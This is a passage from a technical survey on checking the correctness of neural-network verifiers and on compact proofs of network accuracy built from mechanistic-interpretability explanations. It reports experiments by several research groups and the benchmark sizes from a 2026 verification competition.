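Isac and colleagues saw failures like this in their ACAS Xu experiment, where 77 of more than 1.46 million leaves failed the check. The failures were spread over 16 of the 113 UNSAT results, with an unusually large number in one query. The researchers passed each failed leaf to cvc5, a general-purpose logic solver that typically uses more reliable arithmetic. It confirmed all 77 as UNSAT, taking less than 20 seconds for each, which showed that Marabou's answers were right even though some of its proofs were wrong.

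A leaf that fails its check needs more work, but the failure doesn't show that the network is unsafe. Marabou handles most cases quickly, and cvc5, a slower and more careful solver, handles the few that remain. The user then has to trust cvc5 for those leaves as well, unless it supplies a proof that can go into the tree. General-purpose solvers also have bugs, as Philipp's project showed.

Rejecting the certificate is still right until someone resolves the failed leaves. A bad list of multipliers doesn't show whether a good one exists. A checker that ignored 77 failures in 1.46 million because the rate was low could also ignore a leaf containing a real counterexample.

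A failed APTP certificate can be more informative. If Gurobi finds a solution at a leaf, the solution includes input values on which an engineer can run the network. If the output violates the property, the input is a counterexample and the verifier was wrong. If it doesn't, rounding error may have produced the solution. If Gurobi runs out of time, the verifier's result is neither confirmed nor refuted.

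### Verifiers that still return only a verdict

Elboher and colleagues and Duong and colleagues both wrote in 2025 that most existing tools produced no formal proofs. Duong and colleagues had to modify α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which came first and fourth in the 2026 competition, to get certificates from them. None of these projects produced certificates for Vibecheck or PyRAT, which came second and third. Marabou was not among the thirteen tools ranked that year.

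Adding certificates to a verifier that splits on neurons takes little work, because it only has to record which neuron phases led to each case it rules out. Checking the certificates is harder. The APTP checker didn't support residual networks, a common type of image model, so Duong and colleagues left them out of their experiments. Marabou's certificates didn't cover many of the relaxations that make modern verifiers fast. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues expected these to be harder to support because the checker would need a proof that each relaxation was valid. An engineer who insists on a certificate may therefore have to use a slower verifier or a smaller network.

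## Verifiers and checkers that have themselves been proved correct

A checker like Marabou's can have bugs, so several groups have proved theorems about the tools themselves. Such a theorem applies to every certificate or network the tool will process, including those never tested. But it covers only what its statement mentions, so the statement needs to be read more closely than it usually is when a tool is called "verified".

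### The Imandra checker

Desmartin and colleagues rewrote Marabou's checker in Imandra and proved this theorem about it:

If the checker accepts a certificate for a query, no assignment of values to the query's variables satisfies all its equations, bounds and ReLU constraints.

The proof follows the certificate's tree from the leaves to the root. At a leaf, the Farkas lemma rules out a solution. At a split, Desmartin and colleagues had to prove that any solution of the query above the split also solves one of the queries below it. If neither branch has a solution, the query above them has none either, and repeating this step up the tree shows that the original query has no solution.

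Imandra computes with exact numbers of any length, so no leaf can pass because of a rounding error. The checker and its proof are also written in the same language, which avoids a mismatch between the program that runs and the one the theorem is about.

Imandra's reported time to check a certificate is 4.56 to 4.76 times Marabou's time to solve the original query. For 276 queries about a vehicle collision network with 137 ReLUs, Marabou took 5.40 seconds on average and Imandra 24.64. For 180 queries about a robot controller with 32 ReLUs, the averages were 5.62 and 26.72 seconds. An engineer who wants the proved check therefore waits between five and six times as long as one who accepts Marabou's verdict unchecked. Marabou's C++ checker took 0.003 and 0.03 seconds on the two sets, so Imandra was roughly 8,000 and 900 times slower.

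Desmartin and colleagues attribute the slowness to exact arithmetic and simple lists, which make proofs easier, so there may be room for improvement. The averages leave out 50 certificates of 5 megabytes or more. Both checkers accepted every certificate in the comparison, which is mild evidence that the C++ checker was right about these queries.

The theorem has two gaps. One is that it doesn't cover Marabou's ReLU lemmas, such as h2 = 0 in the small network. The Imandra checker can process these lemmas, but Desmartin and colleagues hadn't yet proved its handling of them sound, and they switched the lemmas off for the experiments. Without them, the small network's certificate needs three leaves instead of two, because Marabou also has to split on the second neuron when the first is active. Desmartin and colleagues consider the lemmas essential for larger networks.

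The other gap is that the theorem takes as given the query that Marabou writes. Suppose Marabou mistakenly recorded 0.4 as the upper limit of both h1 and h2. The false property y ≤ 0.9 would then produce a query with no solution, and the checker would correctly accept the certificate, even though the input (1, 0) gives y = 1. Desmartin and colleagues plan to close this gap with a translation from a readable specification language to the query that is proved correct.

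### A verifier simple enough to prove

Proving a whole verifier correct is harder than proving a checker correct, because a verifier has much more code. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, estimate that proving a program correct takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. They kept the proof manageable by choosing a method that never splits into cases. They wrote their robustness certifier in Dafny, a language in which programmers state what each function must guarantee and an automatic prover checks that it does.

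The method relies on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function's output can change as its input moves. A classifier usually gives each class a score and answers with the highest. Let m be the lead of the winning class over a rival, and let L be a Lipschitz constant for that lead. Moving the input by a distance ε can reduce the lead by at most L·ε, so the winner stays ahead if

m > L·ε

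and every distance below m/L is safe. With one constant for all rivals, checking the runner-up would be enough. Tobler and colleagues compute a separate constant for each pair of classes, which is more precise, so their certifier checks every rival.

In the small network, let y be the score for "far apart" and a constant 0.5 the score for "close". At (0.9, 0.1) the lead is 0.3. To find L, the certifier multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. The first layer turns the difference (1, −1) into (2, −2), a factor of 2. A ReLU never increases a difference, and adding h1 and h2 contributes a factor of at most √2. This gives L = 2√2, or about 2.83, and a safe distance of 0.3/2.83, or about 0.106. (Distance here is straight-line distance, not the change in each input separately.)

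The true safe distance is twice as large, about 0.212. Multiplying layer by layer doesn't account for the fact that the two neurons are never active together, and neither did the interval bounds. In a deep network this looseness can multiply from layer to layer, so the method is useful mainly for networks trained to keep L small. The certifier also can't yet handle constants added to a neuron's sum, so the constant score in this example would require an extension, which Tobler and colleagues expect to be straightforward.

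An estimate of L that is too low makes unsafe distances look safe. An earlier certifier by Klas Leino and colleagues used the power method, which repeatedly applies a layer's weights to a random vector and measures how much the vector grows. The estimate approaches the true factor from below, so stopping early gives too small a value. An unlucky starting vector can even give 0, as (1, 1) would for the small network's first layer, which cancels equal inputs. With L = 0, every distance would look safe.

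Tobler and colleagues instead used Gram iteration, which approaches the stretch factor from above. It multiplies the weight matrix by its transpose, then repeats this with each result, and each multiplication squares the stretch factor. The square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries is never less than its stretch factor. Computing this value for the final matrix and taking a square root for each squaring therefore gives an upper bound on the weight matrix's stretch factor.

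Tobler and colleagues also found two programming mistakes in the earlier certifier. One was a tiny constant, added to avoid division by zero, which distorted the result when the weights were small. To exploit it, they repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a digit classifier and doubled those in the next, which left the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported that the network classified 98.42% of the test images both correctly and robustly at distance 1.58, but they found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified as robust. The other mistake made the certifier accept any output in which all classes tied as robust at any distance, although an answer is least robust when there is a tie.

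The Dafny proof rules out both mistakes. It shows that if the certifier accepts an output at distance ε, no input within ε of the original changes the network's answer. The proof takes three standard facts about vectors and matrices as axioms.

Proving the code correct barely reduced its precision. On a digit classifier with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, the proved certifier accepted 95.74% of 10,000 test images at distance 0.3, and the unproved one accepted 95.76%. Attack programs showed that the true figure could be at most 1.72 percentage points higher. Computing L took 17 minutes, and each image then took about 8 milliseconds.

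### Proofs about exact networks and counterexamples in rounded ones

The Dafny certifier calculates with exact fractions, so rounding can't affect its own calculations. However, its theorem also assumes that the network computes exactly, a gap that Tobler and colleagues acknowledged. Murray (2026) asked in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* whether this gap matters in practice. It might not, since L is usually too large and the resulting safety margin could absorb the rounding error.

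For the three networks in the original experiments, the certifier's guarantee nearly holds in single-precision arithmetic. Murray found inputs that were certified as robust but that a single-precision network misjudged, only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the distances used in practice, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search around ordinary test images found no counterexamples.

The result changed when Murray altered the weights. He added a million to every neuron in the digit classifier's last hidden layer and made the output layer subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes cancel almost perfectly, and L stays the same. In single precision they don't cancel, because representable numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart. If a million were added to the small network's output and then subtracted in single precision, y = 0.52 could become 0.5, and the answer would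 change from "far apart" to "close".

The altered digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at distance 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within that distance that the network classified differently. Similar changes to a clothing classifier and a photograph classifier produced 204 and 370 false guarantees. The search can miss counterexamples, so the real numbers may be higher. These results don't contradict the theorem in Dafny, because it doesn't cover the rounded network.

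A larger L wouldn't help. Rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the rounded network has no useful Lipschitz constant. Murray's remedy keeps the constant for the exact network and bounds the effect of rounding separately, in three steps:

1. The exact lead at the original input is at least the observed lead minus a rounding allowance E1.
2. The exact lead at any input within ε is lower by at most L·ε.
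3. The rounded lead at that input is lower again by at most a second allowance, E2.

The certifier therefore accepts only if

m − L·ε − E1 − E2 > 0

where m is now the lead that the rounded network actually shows. It works out the allowances layer by layer and also checks that no number grows too large for the format. For the small network at ε = 0.1, about 0.017 of the lead is left to cover the allowances. Ordinary single-precision errors of around 10⁻⁷ fit easily, but a detour through a million, with errors of up to 0.03 each time, doesn't.

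The new check rejected every false guarantee Murray had found and accepted none for the altered networks at the usual distances. The table shows what was lost by using it on the original networks. The preparation times were measured on different laptops.

| Network | Accepted, exact network | Accepted, rounded network | Accepted after measuring | Preparation, Dafny certifier | Preparation, Murray's certifier |
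|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% | 17 minutes | 5.5 seconds |
| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% | 20 minutes | 10.3 seconds |
| Photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% | 19 hours | 19.5 seconds |

"Measuring" means also running the network in double precision before deployment to see how far rounding moves its values, instead of assuming the worst at every layer. Murray attributes the heavy loss on photographs to their large input values relative to the distance certified, since larger values produce larger rounding errors. The network's size doesn't explain the loss, because a network with the same hidden layers, trained on handwritten characters, lost only 1.16 percentage points.

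Preparation is faster because Murray replaced most of the exact fractions with double-precision arithmetic and proved a bound on the rounding error. He proved the theory in Rocq, assuming a few standard facts about matrices as axioms. The pen-and-paper proof of the rounding bound holds for any order of addition, but the Rocq proof covers only one fixed order. Neither proof covers processors that combine several operations into one or use special low-precision formats.

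The program that produced these figures is about 2,000 lines of Python, and nobody has proved it correct. So an engineer can use proved code that gives a theorem about an idealized network, or unproved code that gives a theorem about the rounded network. Murray compared the Python program's exact calculations with the Dafny certifier's on three networks, and they matched. This is evidence for the part the two programs share, but the evidence for the new rounding allowances is careful reading and the counterexamples they rejected.

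### Proving the rules for every architecture

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN are too large to be proved correct as a whole, but the rules they use to compute bounds are short. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, a tool that automatically checks whether such rules are sound. A developer writes the rules in ConstraintFlow, a small language made for this purpose, and ProveSound turns the soundness check into a query for a general-purpose logic solver.

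One common rule covers a ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. It states that the output h satisfies

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With l = −1 and u = 1, this is the upper line used for the small network earlier. The solver looks for values of l, u and z that meet the conditions but break the conclusion, and finds none. If the developer forgot to subtract l in the numerator, the solver could return l = −1, u = 1 and z = 1, where the rule would give an upper limit of 0.5 although the true output is 1.

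Proving that the rules work for every network is harder, because no query can fully describe networks of every shape. But each application of a rule involves only one neuron, the neurons that feed it, and any others that appear in their bounds. ProveSound builds a "symbolic network" from just these neurons, with unknowns in place of their values and bounds. It adds neurons only when the rule refers to them and assumes nothing about how they connect to the rest. If the rule turns correct bounds into correct bounds in the symbolic network, it does so at every step in a real network with any number of layers. Singh and colleagues prove that this reasoning is valid.

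A ProveSound proof covers every architecture in which no neuron has more inputs than a maximum set by the developer, so that maximum has to be large enough for the networks in question. Some rules also repeat a substitution until they reach the input layer, and the number of repetitions isn't known in advance. For these rules, the developer has to supply an invariant, a statement that stays true after each repetition. If the invariant is too weak, ProveSound may fail to prove a sound rule.

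ProveSound checks the mathematics of a verifier, not its code. Singh and colleagues chose this approach because libraries such as auto_LiRPA are large and hard to analyse directly. ProveSound would probably have missed the pooling bug in auto_LiRPA, which was a mistake in the code rather than in the underlying mathematics.

### Putting the network inside the proof assistant

Mistakes like the pooling bug can arise because one program runs the network and another computes its bounds, and the two can interpret the network file differently. TorchLean (2026), a framework in Lean, uses one definition of the network for execution, bounding and certificate checking. If that definition moved the pooling window by the wrong amount, the network would also run that way, so the bounds would still be correct for the network that runs, and ordinary accuracy tests might reveal the mistake. A 2025 formalization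 of feed-forward networks in Isabelle also lets a proof assistant reason about the network itself.

The advantage depends on the deployed network running from the same definition used in the proof. If a team proves a property in Lean but runs the network with other software on a graphics processor, there are again two interpretations of the network, and someone has to show that they agree. Speed is also likely to be an obstacle, as it is for other large calculations in Lean.

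If a verifier changes often, it is better to prove its checker correct than to prove the verifier itself correct. Marabou's developers can change how it chooses splits without touching the Imandra proof, and if they introduce a bug, it will usually lead to a rejected certificate rather than a false guarantee. A change to the Dafny certifier, however, may require a new proof. But every UNSAT result from Marabou needs its own certificate and a slow check, while the Dafny certifier takes only a few milliseconds per answer after one long preparation. The Dafny certifier therefore suits a system that has to certify its answers while in use, provided the team can train its network with this method in mind.

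Proving a verifier's rules correct helps most while someone is designing the verifier. It gives less support to a particular UNSAT result, because the user still has to trust the code that applied the rules. A theorem proved in a proof assistant matches the network most closely, and a proof assistant would be the natural choice for a small controller whose developers are willing to run the controller from the same definition used in the proof.

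### Who checks the checker

Each of these proofs depends on another program. Imandra accepted the proof about Marabou's checker, Dafny's prover accepted the one about the certifier, and Rocq accepted Murray's theory. Any of these three programs could have soundness bugs, as Lean's kernel did. Someone could prove them correct too, but only by relying on another program.

The doubt shrinks at each step. Few people use Marabou's C++ checker, so a bug there might go unnoticed for years, while a bug in Rocq affects many unrelated proofs and has many more chances to be noticed. A false UNSAT could also get past the Imandra checker because of a bug in Imandra's prover only if the checker contained a real mistake, the prover's bug hid that mistake, and Marabou produced a bad certificate that exploited it. An attacker might arrange this, but it is unlikely to happen by accident.

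In practice, people trust a widely used prover, its compiler and the hardware without verifying them further, and then read what the prover can't check. Murray, for example, developed his Rocq proofs with the AI tools Claude Code and ChatGPT. Once Rocq had checked that the steps followed, he audited the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems to see whether they matched the intended mathematics.

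The axioms need this attention because a single false one can make any statement provable. One of the Dafny certifier's axioms states, in effect, that multiplying a matrix by its transpose squares its stretch factor. If someone had written instead that the factor stays the same, a layer with a single weight of 2 would give 4 = 2, and Dafny could have proved any program correct, including the earlier certifier with its bugs.

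More layers of checking wouldn't have exposed the rounding problem either. Even if Dafny's prover had been perfect and had been proved correct in several other systems, the certifier would still have accepted Murray's altered networks. The problem was visible in the definitions, which give every weight and neuron value the type "real". A reader who knows that deployed networks round their numbers could find it in a few minutes without reading any of the proof.

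## Short proofs as a test of human explanations of a network

Understanding a network can shorten a proof about it, just as recognizing the distance function in the small network made the case split unnecessary. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this to test explanations of networks. They build a proof from a person's explanation, then judge the explanation by how short the proof is and how much it proves. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights which steps the network carries out.

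### From an explanation to a bound

Their theorems state that a network answers at least a share b of all inputs correctly. This guarantee is weaker than a property like y ≤ 1.5, which must hold for every input, because b = 0.95 allows wrong answers on up to one input in twenty. But unlike local robustness, it covers the whole input space.

Each proof relies on a program, C, that reads a network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument, Q, that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running C on a particular network gives b, a lower bound on that network's accuracy. The full proof consists of Q and a record of the run.

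Two programs can compute a lower bound on a network's accuracy without any understanding of the network. One always returns 0, which is quick and correct but useless. The other runs the network on every possible input and returns the exact accuracy, which soon becomes infeasible as the number of inputs grows. A good explanation of the network should allow a program to use far less computation than exhaustive checking and still return a bound close to the true accuracy.

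The bound is correct even if the explanation is wrong, because C uses the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose retraining changes the small network's output to y = 1.02·h1 + 0.97·h2. Someone who still explains the output as a distance can compare the weights with the ideal ones and find that the output differs from the distance by at most 0.03, so y ≤ 1.03. Someone who thinks the network averages its inputs would find differences of up to 1 and could conclude only that y ≤ 2. Both bounds are correct, but only the one from the better explanation is tight enough to prove that y ≤ 1.5. Readers therefore don't have to trust the person who supplied the explanation, just as they don't have to trust the verifier that wrote a certificate.

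### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to return the largest of K numbers. In the main experiment, K was 4 and each number was from 0 to 63, so there were 64⁴ (16,777,216) possible inputs, few enough to check every one. Each network had about 8,300 weights, and on average they gave the right answer on 99.92% of inputs.

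A transformer's attention step gives each number in the input a weight and takes a weighted average of what the numbers contribute to the output. Gross and colleagues found that these transformers give each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, then copy the number with the most weight. For the input (12, 30, 50, 7), nearly all the weight goes to 50. For (12, 49, 50, 7), about 77% goes to 50 and most of the rest to 49, which leaves more room for error. The order of the numbers has little effect on the output, as does a direct path that lets the last number affect it without attention.

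Of the proofs that keep most of the accuracy, the one that needs the least computation uses the fact that attention takes an average. Roughly speaking, a mixture of 12 and 30 can't interfere with the answer more than the worse of the two would alone. So if the network answers 50 for inputs such as (12, 12, 50, 7) and (30, 30, 50, 7), it also answers 50 for (12, 30, 50, 7). The program has to consider only the largest number, the last number and one other, which gives at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations. For each combination, it tries the possible numbers of copies and assumes the least favourable order. Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens (here, the 64 numbers).

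Proofs that take less computation rely on the explanation that much smaller numbers get very little weight. Instead of checking the third number individually, they assume that any sufficiently small number does as much damage as the worst of them. If a number in the input is too close to the largest, these proofs count the network's answer as wrong.

The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with costs rounded to powers of two.

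| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, minimizing terms separately | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores | 2^22 | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, with attention scores bounded most cheaply | 2^21 | 31.6% |

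The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than exhaustive checking and loses less than five percentage points. The next reduction in computation is only a factor of 16, and it loses another 25 points.

The fourth row shows how much a bound can weaken when the worst case of each term is computed separately. Suppose one term is 10 in case A and 0 in case B, while another is −10 in case A and 0 in case B. Their sum is 0 in both cases, but adding their separate minimums gives −10, which would require both cases at once. The interval bound y ≤ 2 on the small network is too loose for the same reason. Gross and colleagues reduced this error by moving the average of one term into the other before minimizing, which raised the bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

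The proofs in the last two rows use more of the explanation but save no computation at this size, partly because Gross and colleagues never found a way to bound the copying step with much less computation. That step takes the same amount of computation whatever they save elsewhere.

Exhaustive checking is feasible for K = 4, so there these proofs are useful mainly as a test of the explanation. With longer inputs, they can prove accuracy where exhaustive checking is infeasible. For K = 20, running the network on every input would take about 2^148 operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and proved an average accuracy of 88.4%. It needed no new explanation, because the networks still attend to the largest number and copy it.

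### What readers have to trust

Gross and colleagues present Q as ordinary mathematics for people to read, and they only sketch some of the proofs. They ran C as a computer program, but the paper leaves out the records of the runs. It therefore doesn't contain a complete proof that a kernel could check, though they expect that the logic behind the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL could express one. A reader who accepts the 95.31% figure has to trust that the program carries out the algorithm in the paper, much as they would have to trust a verifier that gives a verdict without a proof.

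Rounding leaves another gap, because Q concerns real numbers while C and the networks ran in floating-point arithmetic. Closing it would require bounding the rounding error in both C and the network, which Gross and colleagues left to future work. The effect of rounding is probably small for these networks, but Murray's altered classifiers show that it isn't always small.

### Structureless errors

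Any explanation of a network leaves something out, and Gross and colleagues identify these omissions as the main obstacle to shorter proofs. They call them structureless errors, meaning small terms with no pattern that anyone has been able to describe. These errors may do little harm in practice, but without a description of how they combine, a proof has to allow for the worst case.

The attention scores form a table of 64 by 64 entries, one for each pair of last number and attended number. The network computes this table by multiplying four matrices. One simple pattern, in which the score rises with the attended number and hardly depends on the last number, accounts for nearly all of the table. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the strength of this pattern (its singular value) is about 7,440, compared with less than 15 for the next strongest pattern.

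After the main patterns are removed, the shorter proof needs a limit on how far two leftover scores in the same row can differ. Multiplying out the matrices gives the exact value, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that multiplication. The table compares the exact value with limits from several methods. Before a final rescaling, the main pattern adds about 7 to the score for each step from one number to the next. The last column uses that figure to estimate how far apart two numbers must be before the proof can guarantee that the larger gets more attention.

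| Method | Limit on the difference | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying out all four matrices | 1.85 | 1 |
| Comparing entries row by row, with some multiplication | 5.67 | 1 |
| Singular value of the leftover product | 10.7 | 2 |
| Singular values of the four leftover matrices, multiplied | 43 | 7 |
| Comparing entries row by row, without multiplying matrices | 97 | 14 |
| Overall sizes of the four leftover matrices, multiplied | 2,732 | Impossible |

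The last method fails completely because it needs a difference of about 390 between numbers that only run from 0 to 63. Yet the true leftovers amount to about a quarter of one step.

A rough calculation accounts for the size of the gap. Each entry in these matrix products is a sum of 32 terms. If the terms have random signs, most of them cancel, and the sum is typically about √32, or 5.7, times the size of one term. In the worst case nothing cancels, and the sum is 32 times that size, or about 5.7 times the typical value. Multiplying four matrices involves three rounds of such sums, so the worst case can exceed the typical case by a factor of 5.7³, or about 180. In the network, the last method gave an upper limit of 1,932 on the overall size of the leftover table, about 160 times its true size of about 12. The leftovers therefore behave much like random noise, and a better explanation of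 the network might not describe them any further.

Even an unimportant part of the network can ruin a bound in this way. The direct path barely affects the output, but when Gross and colleagues used only singular values to bound its leftover terms, the proof covered 0.0003% of inputs, or about 57 of the 16.8 million. Comparing entries row by row raised coverage to 63.3%. In a deeper network, errors would accumulate over more layers. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small.

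### Adding numbers on a clock

The transformers in the first experiments had no layer of ReLU neurons. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a layer of 512 such neurons in networks that add two numbers modulo 59, so that 50 + 20 gives 11. Earlier researchers had explained most of such a network, but they had relied on running the ReLU layer on every input to establish what it does.

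Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one per neuron. The curve depends on the two numbers, but its slope never exceeds 2, so one calculation can bound the error for all inputs. If a rectangle is 0.1 wide and its height matches the curve at the centre, the curve can differ from that height by at most 0.1 at either edge. The rectangle's area is therefore wrong by at most 0.005. Adding up these bounds takes one step per neuron.

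For the network studied most closely, this method gave an upper bound on the error of between 48% and 70% of the average size of the area, while the true error was between 3% and 5%. The bound is loose because it ignores how rectangles that are too high cancel out those that are too low, which is similar to the problem with structureless errors.

A limit below 100% shows that the explanation is at least partly right, but it is far from guaranteeing correct answers, because it applies to the main part of the layer's output and not to the network's accuracy. Yip and colleagues also found that smaller components, which the rectangles leave out, help the network when the main part gives a weak signal. A successful bound on one component is therefore little evidence that an explanation of the whole network is complete.

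### Choosing between rival explanations

Short proofs have been more useful for comparing explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) examines a task for which two earlier teams had published different explanations. The network receives two rearrangements of five objects and has to predict the result of doing one after the other. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs.

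Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation that combined parts of both, and turned it into a proof in four steps:

1. Build an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which the ideal network prefers the right answer. The symmetry of the explanation makes this the same for every input, so one run is enough.
3. For each input, limit how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones.
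4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the possible difference. The real network must be right on all of them.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input, and proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. For about half of the networks it proved nothing. When the researchers inspected those failures, they found that many of the networks did not fit the explanation, a mismatch they might otherwise have missed. In some, a quantity that should have been constant varied from neuron to neuron, and in others some of the expected neurons were missing.

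Wu and colleagues also built a proof from one of the earlier explanations, and it gave a bound of 0% for every network. The team behind that explanation had supported it by altering parts of a network and observing the effects. Wu and colleagues repeated those alterations on a network that the explanation could not fit, and the effects were in the same direction. This is a good reason to ask for a bound as well, especially since people easily become overconfident when an explanation sounds convincing.

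A bound of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, because a clumsy translation of the explanation into a proof can assume a worse case than necessary. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have done this to the earlier explanation, which made some correct observations. A high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one may result from a poor explanation, an untidy network or an unskilled prover.

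In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare four approaches to interpretability using standards from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy, simplicity and the ability to explain many observations together. They conclude that compact proofs are promising because the method takes many of these standards into account. That seems right for accuracy, which the bound measures, and for simplicity, which is measured by the number of arithmetic operations the proof requires. But that number is only a rough measure of simplicity for people. In Wu's case, the successful explanation uses a branch of algebra that few engineers know, though it made the proof three times faster than exhaustive checking.

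### Heuristic arguments

Requiring a proof to assume the worst about the leftovers may be too strict if they behave like noise. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst cases with typical ones and accepting a "heuristic guarantee". They cite 2022 work by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu on the presumption of independence, which treats quantities as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. For the attention scores, this would mean assuming that the leftovers mostly cancel, which would give an estimate close to the truth.

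The objection is that this gives up the guarantee, and the presumption can fail badly in the small network. If both inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, treating h1 and h2 as independent gives an estimate that y exceeds 1.5 on about 0.26% of inputs. The true figure is 0, because the two neurons are never active together, so the estimate is too cautious. If the second neuron is replaced with a copy of the first, the estimate is still 0.26%, because each neuron on its own behaves as before. But y now exceeds 1.5 on about 3.1% of inputs, twelve times as many as estimated.

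Revising the estimate once someone notices the copied neuron is a reasonable defense for an honestly trained network that people have studied carefully. It doesn't help with a dependence that nobody has noticed or that somebody has hidden. For example, someone who treats unexplained weights as noise would have no reason to expect the hidden counterexamples in SoundnessBench.

Ordinary testing is also an alternative to heuristic arguments. Running one of the transformers on 100,000 random inputs would estimate an accuracy of 99.92% to within about 0.02 percentage points, with 95% confidence. This estimate is far more informative about average accuracy than a proved bound of 95.31%, and it requires no explanation of the network. A heuristic argument would be more valuable for failures too rare to appear in any practical test, but the presumption of independence is also hardest to check for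 those failures.

A proof can still have one advantage over both, which is that its results can be reweighted for any mixture of inputs. According to Gross and colleagues, this works for their proofs because they divide the inputs into groups and bound the accuracy on each. Someone whose inputs always contain one number far above the others could get a much better bound than the average, while a test on random inputs might provide little information about that case.

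### How much of the proof a person can follow

These proofs restore surveyability for the explanation and for Q, but not for the calculation. A person can easily remember that a network attends to the largest number and copies it, and a mathematician can follow the argument that connects this to a bound. The run of C is still too long to read. At one operation per second without sleep, a person would need 24 days for the sub-cubic calculation and more than a year for the cubic one. Both are far shorter than the 4.5 million years needed for exhaustive checking, but in practice people would still rely on a computer.

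The explanation also shows people where to expect mistakes, which a certificate with thousands of cases doesn't. For example, the copying step is unreliable for numbers below about 7, so an engineer would look first at inputs made up entirely of small numbers. Gross and colleagues admit, though, that building the proofs didn't lead them to any qualitatively new insight. The explanation came from standard methods before they built the proofs.

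All three experiments used small networks with a single layer of attention or hidden neurons, on tasks where the right answer has an exact mathematical definition. Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether the method can work for larger models, and say that this depends largely on whether people can explain such models faithfully. Verifiers that use branch and bound don't need such explanations, and have produced checkable certificates for networks about 200 times as large as these transformers, although only for local robustness.

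## Large models, specifications and certification practice

The 2026 verification competition included networks much larger than those in the certificate experiments. The largest, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters (weights and added constants). But a network's parameter count is a poor guide to how much a proof about it covers. A query about a huge network may allow only a single pixel to change, and it may leave out the requirement people care about.

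### What the largest queries cover

The table lists some of the 2026 benchmarks, with sizes reported by Ladner and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Parameters | What may vary |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | Between one and all 150,528 pixel values |
| Generated road images | 0.5 to 68 million | Five numbers, within small ranges |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | Two numbers, each from −2 to 2 |
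| Indoor photographs | 0.5 to 7.4 million | All pixels, within the range produced by a tiny camera movement |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | All 3,072 pixel values, each by 1/255 of its range |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Two to six numbers, over the whole bounded state space |

The lattice networks are smaller than their weight matrices suggest, because their designers had to rearrange them into a form most verifiers accept, which filled the matrices with zeros. For the indoor photographs, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees, far less than a robot would deliberately move. The vision transformers have only two or three layers, and they classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The tiny control networks at the bottom of the table have the most ambitious property, which covers every state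 the system can be in.

Developers can train a network so that proofs about larger changes succeed, but the network becomes less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed one of the benchmarks, trained networks with leading methods of this kind to sort small photographs into ten categories. One network classified 83.54% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that it would still classify 66.04% correctly if each pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified 57.19% correctly and was provably robust to such changes on 35.49%. Across six such networks, about 5% of 60,000 queries were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

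Memory is another limit. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that verifiers normally keep the weights and their own bounding calculations on one graphics processor. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided both the weights and the calculations between two processors, peak memory fell by half, but the bounds became looser with depth. For a network with six layers of 256 neurons, the bounds moved by more than 700, so they were still correct but probably useless. Dividing only the stored weights kept the bounds identical and cut peak memory by 34% to 39%. During branch and bound, however, the values that the verifier keeps for each neuron to tighten its bounds used most of the memory, so dividing the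 weights solves only part of the problem.

### Language models

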